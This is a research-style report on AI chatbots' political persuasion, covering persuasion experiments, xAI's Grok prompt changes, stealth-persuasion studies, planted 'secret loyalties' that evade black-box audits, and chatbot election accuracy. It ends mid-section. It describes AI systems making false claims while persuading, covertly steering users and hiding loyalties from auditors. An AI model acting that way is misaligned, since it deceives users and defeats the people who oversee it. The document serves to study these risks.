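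Someone who wants to misuse an assistant therefore doesn't need to order it to lie. An instruction to "use plenty of evidence" for one side looks harmless in a system prompt. In these experiments, it made the assistant more persuasive but also led to more false claims, and a user cannot check 25 claims in nine minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every advantage at once. They selected the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. The conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

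### Voters choosing between real candidates

People may care little about many of those 707 issues, so a choice they care about is a better test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

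In these election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, without a control group that received no persuasion. On a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), the two American groups ended up 2.9 points apart. The gap was 10 points in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and about the same in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Because each gap combines the effects of two chatbots, a gap of 10 points means that each chatbot pushed its listeners about 5 points in its own direction.

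Chatbots' effects on political views can be large compared with those of political advertising. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbots also changed how some participants said they would vote. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot instead of its rival were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would choose Carney's party. The equivalent figures in the United States were 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump.

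Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, which may be why their views moved less. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Lin and colleagues asked about 500 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 who did not start with an extreme view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people resist false claims better when they feel sure of the answer. The experiment also suggests that local contests and obscure ballot questions are easier targets than presidential races, though the sample was small.

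The American chatbots were also meant to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, for instance by saying that one ballot makes no difference. The stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points among their own candidate's supporters. The arguments for staying at home had no detectable effect.

Facts mattered here as well. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid specific facts, the gap between the two groups fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and to about 2 in Poland. Without facts, the Polish chatbot arguing for Nawrocki pushed his supporters slightly towards his opponent. Withholding personal information from the chatbot made no clear difference.

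The evidence that these effects lasted is weaker than the headlines suggest. More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Those whose preferences had moved during the conversation had kept about a third of the change, on average. But when Lin and colleagues compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, the remaining gap was about a quarter of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They argue that this comparison lacked the statistical power to detect a partly faded effect, and their simulations support this. Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence of lasting effects in the UK is statistically much stronger.

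The chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates were less accurate in all three countries, despite instructions to be factual. The gap was 22.5 points out of 100 in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. The US pattern also appeared in twelve other models when Lin and colleagues had them answer participants' opening messages. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasive AI exploits imbalances in what models "know".

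An AI model from Perplexity did this scoring. To test it for bias, the researchers showed 80 of its judgements to a crowd of about 800 Democrats and Republicans, in nearly equal numbers, which leaned towards agreeing with every one. But the scores measured more than factual error. The model gave zero to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, partly because each was one-sided. Some of the American gap may therefore come from how the model treated praise for each candidate, so the gap is not a count of lies.

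### Newer models and real campaign advertisements

Unlike these two studies, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots directly against campaign material. Its two experiments involved 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The chatbots argued about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges, and about a $15 minimum wage. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so their figures look larger than those from the UK, which average movements along a scale.

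On tuition fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, they raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because the video failed to play and the researchers had to adjust a figure from an earlier experiment. The chatbots also had more time, typically writing more than 600 words per conversation, and a longer video might have closed some of the gap. But campaigns do buy short advertisements, so the comparison is fair for a campaign deciding where to spend money, if it could get voters to have the conversation.

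Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, but the order at the top and bottom was similar on both issues. Despite their safety training, the models almost always argued for their assigned side, though Claude refused in one conversation.

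Chen and colleagues also found that facts do not always make a model more persuasive. They used the same information instructions as Hackenburg and colleagues and saw no overall benefit. Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5 fell from 20.4 points to 11. Without these instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations that contained more of these appeals, but not in those that contained more numbers and sources. The study did not assign these tactics at random, so a model may have suggested action more often to people who were already changing their minds.

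Chen and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from those of Lin and colleagues because forbidding a model to use facts may harm its performance in other ways. This cannot explain the UK results, which came from adding an instruction. The UK experiments covered hundreds of issues, while Chen and colleagues covered only two. This supports the information finding as a general tendency, though the finding is a poor guide to what any one model will do.

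### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could change what people do, rather than only what they say in a survey. The study used 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a petition, while a control group discussed something non-political with an AI. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

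The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave more to the organisations behind the petitions, but only about 8 pence more per person in the first experiment. When they could send a donation to a different charity, the persuaded group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the organisation behind the petition.

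The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically none, across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Providing information again did well at changing opinions, even with newer models. It raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations in the first experiment, against 0.07 for other instructions. But it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan exactly when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model mix all the strategies.

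The correlation compares groups of participants who had different kinds of conversation, not individuals, so it cannot show whether the people who signed had changed their minds. With only 15 and eight groups to compare, it could also miss a moderate relationship, particularly since all eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already had. In other words, they persuaded some people and mobilised others. Mobilisation may be easier to abuse, because a controller who wants to affect an election does not have to change anyone's mind. An assistant could encourage only the users who already favour one candidate to act, and a fact-checker reading the conversations would find no false claim. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, and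 Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effect extends to harder or more consequential acts.

### What trust contributes

Participants' trust in AI may explain part of these effects, but the experiments were not designed to isolate its role. Lin and colleagues searched their data for traits that predicted how far people's views moved. In Canada, the most important predictor was general trust in AI, and people with more of it moved further. In Poland, it was age, with older people moving less. The researchers ran these searches after seeing the main results, and people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, so the Canadian finding is at most weak evidence that trust made people easier to persuade.

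Whether participants knew the chatbot's purpose also matters, and accounts differ. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the election experiments, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. The researchers revealed the chatbot's instructions only afterwards. In the UK experiments of 2025, the consent form mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model.

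Most people probably realised that the AI was promoting a candidate, since every message praised the same one. Their views still shifted, so an AI system can persuade people without hiding its intentions. Much of the effect may come from arguments that people could examine and reject, which is reassuring. But it is worrying that telling users an assistant has a political aim may not protect them much.

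A reputation for neutrality may still be useful to a manipulator. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot tended to be less persuasive when it openly challenged or rebutted participants and more persuasive when it affirmed their concerns. These are only associations, but they suggest that people resist a chatbot more when it sounds like an opponent. If so, whoever controls an assistant has a reason to keep its bias small enough to escape notice.

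To measure how much trust adds to persuasion, researchers would need to give people identical arguments and vary only what they believe about the source, for example by attributing the arguments to a neutral assistant, a party's chatbot or a stranger. The large studies varied the model and its instructions instead, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from confidence in AI.

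### What paid conversations cannot show

Paying participants solves the hardest problem in political persuasion, which is getting people's attention. People in all these experiments had agreed to take part and had few distractions. Outside an experiment, they can close the window or ask about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because the long, information-filled conversations that persuade people best are also the ones they are least likely to seek out.

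The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation. As a rough calculation, suppose a conversation changes the vote of 3 people in every 100. If one voter in 20 has that conversation, it changes 0.15% of votes, and if half of all voters have it, 1.5%. The survey experiments estimate only the effect per conversation. The number of voters reached depends on how many people bring political questions to an assistant, and whether its owner has it raise politics unprompted.

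Surveys can also exaggerate change. Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing a case for Carney may move a slider partly out of politeness, or because she guesses the researchers want her to. Real petition signatures are better evidence, since people who sign give up some privacy and get a stream of emails. No experiment described here measured whether anyone's actual vote changed.

In real campaigns, the effects of equally good rival chatbots might largely cancel out. The two Canadian chatbots had nearly equal effects, 4.6 points for Carney and 5.2 for Poilievre. But voters would have to hear from both sides, and someone who takes all her political questions to one assistant hears only the side that its controller has chosen.

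## Can whoever controls a trusted assistant secretly steer its users?

Whoever controls a real assistant can decide what it says when a candidate or a tax comes up, but cannot pay users to discuss these subjects, as researchers do. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed the political answers of its chatbot, Grok, by rewriting its instructions. This shows that a controller can steer an assistant, but it is much less clear that a controller can steer what users think without their noticing. In the best test so far, eight weeks of hidden argument changed opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation did.

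### Where a controller can intervene

A controller can influence users at five main points, and outsiders can see some of them better than others.

| What the controller changes | How it could steer users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions favour one side | Only the answers, unless the company publishes the prompt or the assistant reveals it |
| Post-training | The model itself acquires a leaning | Only the answers, because companies rarely release their training data |
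| Sources | The assistant searches some websites and ignores others | Links in the answer, but not the pages left out |
| Suggested questions and wording | Users drift towards a subject or finish a sentence differently | The suggestions, but not the reason for them |
| Paid placement | Users see what an advertiser has paid for | The advertisement, but not why the system chose it for that user |

A published system prompt can omit things that shape an assistant's answers. On controversial questions, Grok 4 would first look up Musk's opinions. Its reasoning included a search for his views when someone asked about US immigration policy, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder pointed out that the published prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and instructed the model to find sources representing all sides. The behaviour may have come from training or from instructions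 that xAI had not published. Users discovered it only because Grok displayed its reasoning.

The choice of sources can have effects the controller does not expect. In research described by Stanford APARC, letting models search X made their party recommendations in Japan more left-leaning, although American experience had suggested the opposite. A model could also draw on the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as ordinary news media.

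Advertising is the most visible of the five. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026). They appear on the free and low-cost versions. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. A language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI is still changing the rules, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes between March and August.

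In September OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business has paid for. If she recognises the advertisement, she is not being steered secretly, but she may carry over some of her trust in ChatGPT to the agent. Software that can detect when someone is ready to buy running shoes could probably also detect when she is ready to hear about a political candidate.

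Governments can also pressure those who control AI assistants. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* describes how the Trump administration used executive orders and federal buying power to push AI companies away from what it calls "woke" ideology.

### Grok's changing instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. When a baseball podcast asked it for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok supplied them and then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

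When one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. SpaceDaily, which reported the exchange, noted that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of pushing for genocide. Chatbots often give false accounts of their own instructions, but xAI confirmed part of this one, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies.

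xAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that somebody had got around its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person. It promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt and a round-the-clock monitoring team. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

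xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that an xAI cofounder attributed this to an employee who had made the change without approval. If both explanations are true, one person at xAI could twice rewrite the political answers of a widely used assistant before anyone stopped them. If they are false, the company did it. Either way, users noticed the May change quickly because it was so clumsy, and a prompt that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

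The changes in July 2025 were less conspicuous. Fortune (2025) reported that after xAI edited the prompt again, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat changed overnight to low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises.

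New York Times reporters measured the overall shift by giving Grok its successive system prompts and asking it the same 41 political questions each time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). A system prompt can therefore steer an assistant, though not very precisely. The steering was only partly secret, because Musk had publicly called Grok too "woke" and said he was fixing it, but users who hadn't read his posts might not have known this.

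### A lean without a known motive

In October 2026, the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of 479 American races. The researchers asked three times per race, through the companies' developer interfaces. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time.

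Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) gives the percentages for each model's party picks as shares of all answers, but they exclude refusals and picks of other candidates. The counts in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, show that GPT picked a Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,437 answers (75%) and Grok picked a Republican in 952 of its answers (66%).

GPT's and Grok's preferences seem to have different sources. When the researchers turned off web search for 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, a Republican in one and nobody in five. Grok refused to choose in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is largely built into the model, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers pointed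 to a Christian conservative voter guide and 41% to X.

The researchers also found that a request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that they had not written and could not read or remove. These might be political instructions or routine formatting, and nobody outside xAI can tell which. OpenAI replied that the test does not reflect what people normally see in ChatGPT. Both companies' consumer apps did refuse the question, although Parikh says he got around the refusals with simple prompts.

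### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Changing an assistant's answers matters politically only if the answers change users' minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether they do among people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They then recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who could import their preferences from their usual assistant.

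For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
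- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot in the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it can come up naturally when people discuss jobs, money or AI. AI companies might also want to promote it.

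Even so, the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and economic "conversation starters" to the home page. These raised the share to 60% by the end, but the assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

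| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the test the researchers had registered in advance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The one-point change in support for monthly payments could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

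### Why so little persuasion got through

Many people never saw the argument, so the average for the whole group understates its effect on those who did. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If the hidden instruction affected nobody else, the effect per person reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

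That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If everyone reached had moved by 0.36, the group average would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Missing half the group would therefore have roughly halved the effect, so something else must have cut it by a further factor of about five.

The argument itself was probably too slight. One or two sentences about basic income in a conversation about household budgets contain much less argument than several minutes of facts and rebuttals. Having more of these conversations did not seem to help either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening with each person. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the two groups' attitudes moved about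 equally.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, double the overall figure. This is weak evidence of fading, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing their data and people who had recently discussed money may differ from the others.

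The experiment does not settle whether trust makes hidden persuasion more effective. Participants who had trusted the platform beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who had not trusted it moved by 0.021. This roughly threefold difference would be important if it were real, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38).

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and slightly more inclined to persuade them than the control group did, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that tried this could lose customers. That is possible, but the stealth group reported about as much trust in the assistant as the other participants and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is weak evidence either way,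 because the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

### How far the result extends

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. Participants were paid to use the assistant, and the added news stories and conversation starters gave it more chances to mention basic income. Participants also held weaker views on basic income than most people hold on abortion or a presidential candidate.

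Other features of the study probably made it harder to steer participants. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and a second AI model removed some mentions that seemed forced. The researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, although post-training and reward models had large effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. They also did not slant the assistant's sources in the main experiment. Participants had known the assistant for only a month, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

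A company could remove most of these restraints, but each step would risk discovery. Users become suspicious when an assistant mentions a policy more often, and slanting answers across many subjects gives outside testers more to find. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a smaller experiment on the same platform produced a larger effect with a hidden instruction.

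### When the user raises the subject

Before the main experiment, the researchers had randomly given each participant's assistant a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with their assistant. Attitudes in the group whose assistants argued for the benefits moved 0.17 standard deviations towards that view, about five times the stealth effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had practically disappeared after nine weeks.

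The instruction was as secret as the one about basic income, but this time users were already discussing the subject. An assistant doesn't have to bring up voting when a voter sends it a photograph of her ballot. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade, though this probably applies less to obscure local contests.

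Earlier research on biased assistants also assigned users the subject from the start. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They divided the money, discussed their choices with the assistant and then divided it again. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

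In the other task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Four-fifths began by asking what the topic was. The biased assistants usually moved opinions in their own direction, even among people from the opposing party. However, on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal assistant moved opinions no further than the neutral one, because the neutral assistant also moved both parties that way, though nobody had told it to.

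Participants who recognised the assistant's bias were influenced about as much as those who did not, while people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Neither comparison was randomised. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told randomly chosen participants that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and this warning made it less persuasive. The two results are compatible if people resist an assistant they think is working against their side more than one that merely seems slanted.

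An assistant can also steer people while they write. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had a writing assistant that suggested ways to finish their sentences with arguments for one side. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale than those of people without the assistant. This was true even of people who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes did not prevent the shift in opinion.

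Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had found a similar effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In the newer experiments, suggestions changed opinions more than similar material shown as ordinary text, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, so reading the arguments doesn't fully explain the effect. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), another part of the explanation is that writers with an AI assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and extending the ones on the screen.

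The half-point shift in the writing experiment is about as large as the one produced by the open conversation about basic income, and ten times the effect of eight weeks of secret steering. The comparison is rough because the issues and questions differ, and participants in the writing experiment gave their opinions soon after finishing their essays. But in every experiment with a sizeable effect, participants had been led to think about the subject. A controller who wants to influence an election secretly would therefore gain most from voters who have already asked the assistant for help.

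### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is harder to detect than a changed system prompt, which is text that an employee can find and a company can publish. The loyalty is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read it directly from them. It may also appear only with certain users or in certain situations, so the model passes ordinary tests.

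Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of a small open model to favour one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It almost never did so when the user's views were different or another politician was involved, and its behaviour in everyday conversations hardly changed.

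The researchers then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty only by talking to the model. None of their five standard methods worked unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditor that held whole conversations also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without being given the politician's name.

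Checking the training data worked much better. An AI model that read samples of the data could pick out the planted conversations, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of it. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier research in which direct questioning never revealed a model's hidden objective, but tools for examining the model's internal workings could recover it. These experiments used models that researchers had tampered with themselves, so they show that a hidden loyalty is possible but are not evidence that any company has built one into a public assistant.

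Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect hidden persuasion because it has to appear in what the assistant says. This is a good argument about attempts to influence millions of voters, since a secret loyalty that appeared often enough to swing an election would probably also appear in some tester's conversations. The argument is weaker for a loyalty that affects only a few important users, such as ministers or generals.

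Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems secretly loyal to the heads of institutions a key risk factor for coups. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems did much of these people's work and were secretly loyal to one leader, that leader would need fewer people to cooperate. The risk depends on governments giving AI systems far more authority than an assistant that answers questions has, and on the loyalty surviving whatever checks those governments make.

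In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the most effective check for a secret loyalty in an assistant requires access to the training data. It could help an honest company catch an employee who had planted such a loyalty, but if the company's leaders had ordered it, they would control the data.

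## What do assistants tell voters, and can outsiders corrupt the answers?

In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, 8% of American adults, or roughly 21 million people, said they ask AI chatbots about elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of those who asked chatbots wanted to know about candidates or issues, and *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists fact-checking as another common purpose.

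Other surveys produce much larger numbers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had used AI to look up election information. "AI" may include the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's June report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of adults read such summaries, while about half use chatbots at all and 13% get news from them. The Conference's chief executive also told Reuters that 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. That figure is harder to reconcile with Pew's 8%, though it may count earlier elections.

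*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,892 registered voters by Caucus AI, a firm that tracks what chatbots tell voters. Of those surveyed, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The share was 21% among those under 35 but only 9% among those undecided about Congress. Undecided voters are the ones a manipulator would most like to reach, but they were less likely than committed voters to look up information at all.

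Some voters want assistants to match them with candidates, not just list positions. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the persuasion experiments, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to an assistant and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics endorsed his picks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

### How accurate are the answers?

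Accuracy depends heavily on the question. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on routine matters such as registration, voting by mail and election dates, checking each factual claim against official state websites. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. In early 2026, none of 402 answers did. ChatGPT's improvement seems real, but Google's result is weaker evidence of accuracy because partway through the test Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which left no factual claims to check.

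Even correct answers left a lot out. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 89% of its answers about governors' races, mainly because Arizona had at least nine candidates and filing was still open. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of all its answers.

The Washington Post gave six chatbots a harder task, asking for a guide to every race at a particular address, using one address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. In 48% of the guides, the chatbots did not say which congressional district the address was in. When they did, they were wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides sent voters to the wrong House race. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Claude said Wyoming's Senate race was between two people who were actually running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

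Forum AI's test covered news more broadly, putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The test failed 90% of answers, but an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so many of the failed answers were factually correct.

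The British think-tank Demos got a similar result before Scotland's parliamentary election in May. More than a third of the answers it collected were inaccurate, and some were damaging. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that several chatbots invented candidates, accusations of nepotism or financial scandals.

So a voter who asks an assistant how to register will probably get a correct answer, but she may well not if she asks who is on her ballot. That is also the question a local newspaper or a neighbour is least likely to be able to answer.

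### Do assistants take sides?

AI companies train their assistants not to tell people whom to vote for. In July, the marketing firm Evertune ran 63,000 prompts through six AI products, and none of the products would name a candidate when asked "who should I vote for" (Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*). But a small change of wording often gets a name. ChatGPT would not recommend a candidate to Chris Johnson, an Atlanta libertarian, until he told it to go by the candidates' voting histories. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor.

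Assistants that match voters to parties can favour some parties without anyone having intended it. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers before the Netherlands' parliamentary election in October 2025. They ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The chatbots tended to match voters on the right with the PVV and voters on the left with GroenLinks–PvdA, and they almost never recommended some of the parties in between.

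MIT researchers ran the largest test of how such leanings vary, putting 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024 until the presidential election in November (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The models' descriptions of the candidates changed over the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, for instance, the models associated her more with words such as "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers do not claim that the change of candidate caused this.

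The models also changed their answers, to varying degrees, when a user said something like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". This makes neutrality hard to test, because an auditor who gives no identity may not see the answer that a voter gets after telling her assistant a lot about herself. Sarah Cen, who led the study, suggests that assistants should start with a fairly generic answer and let the voter's questions shape the rest.

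### Why honest errors help a manipulator

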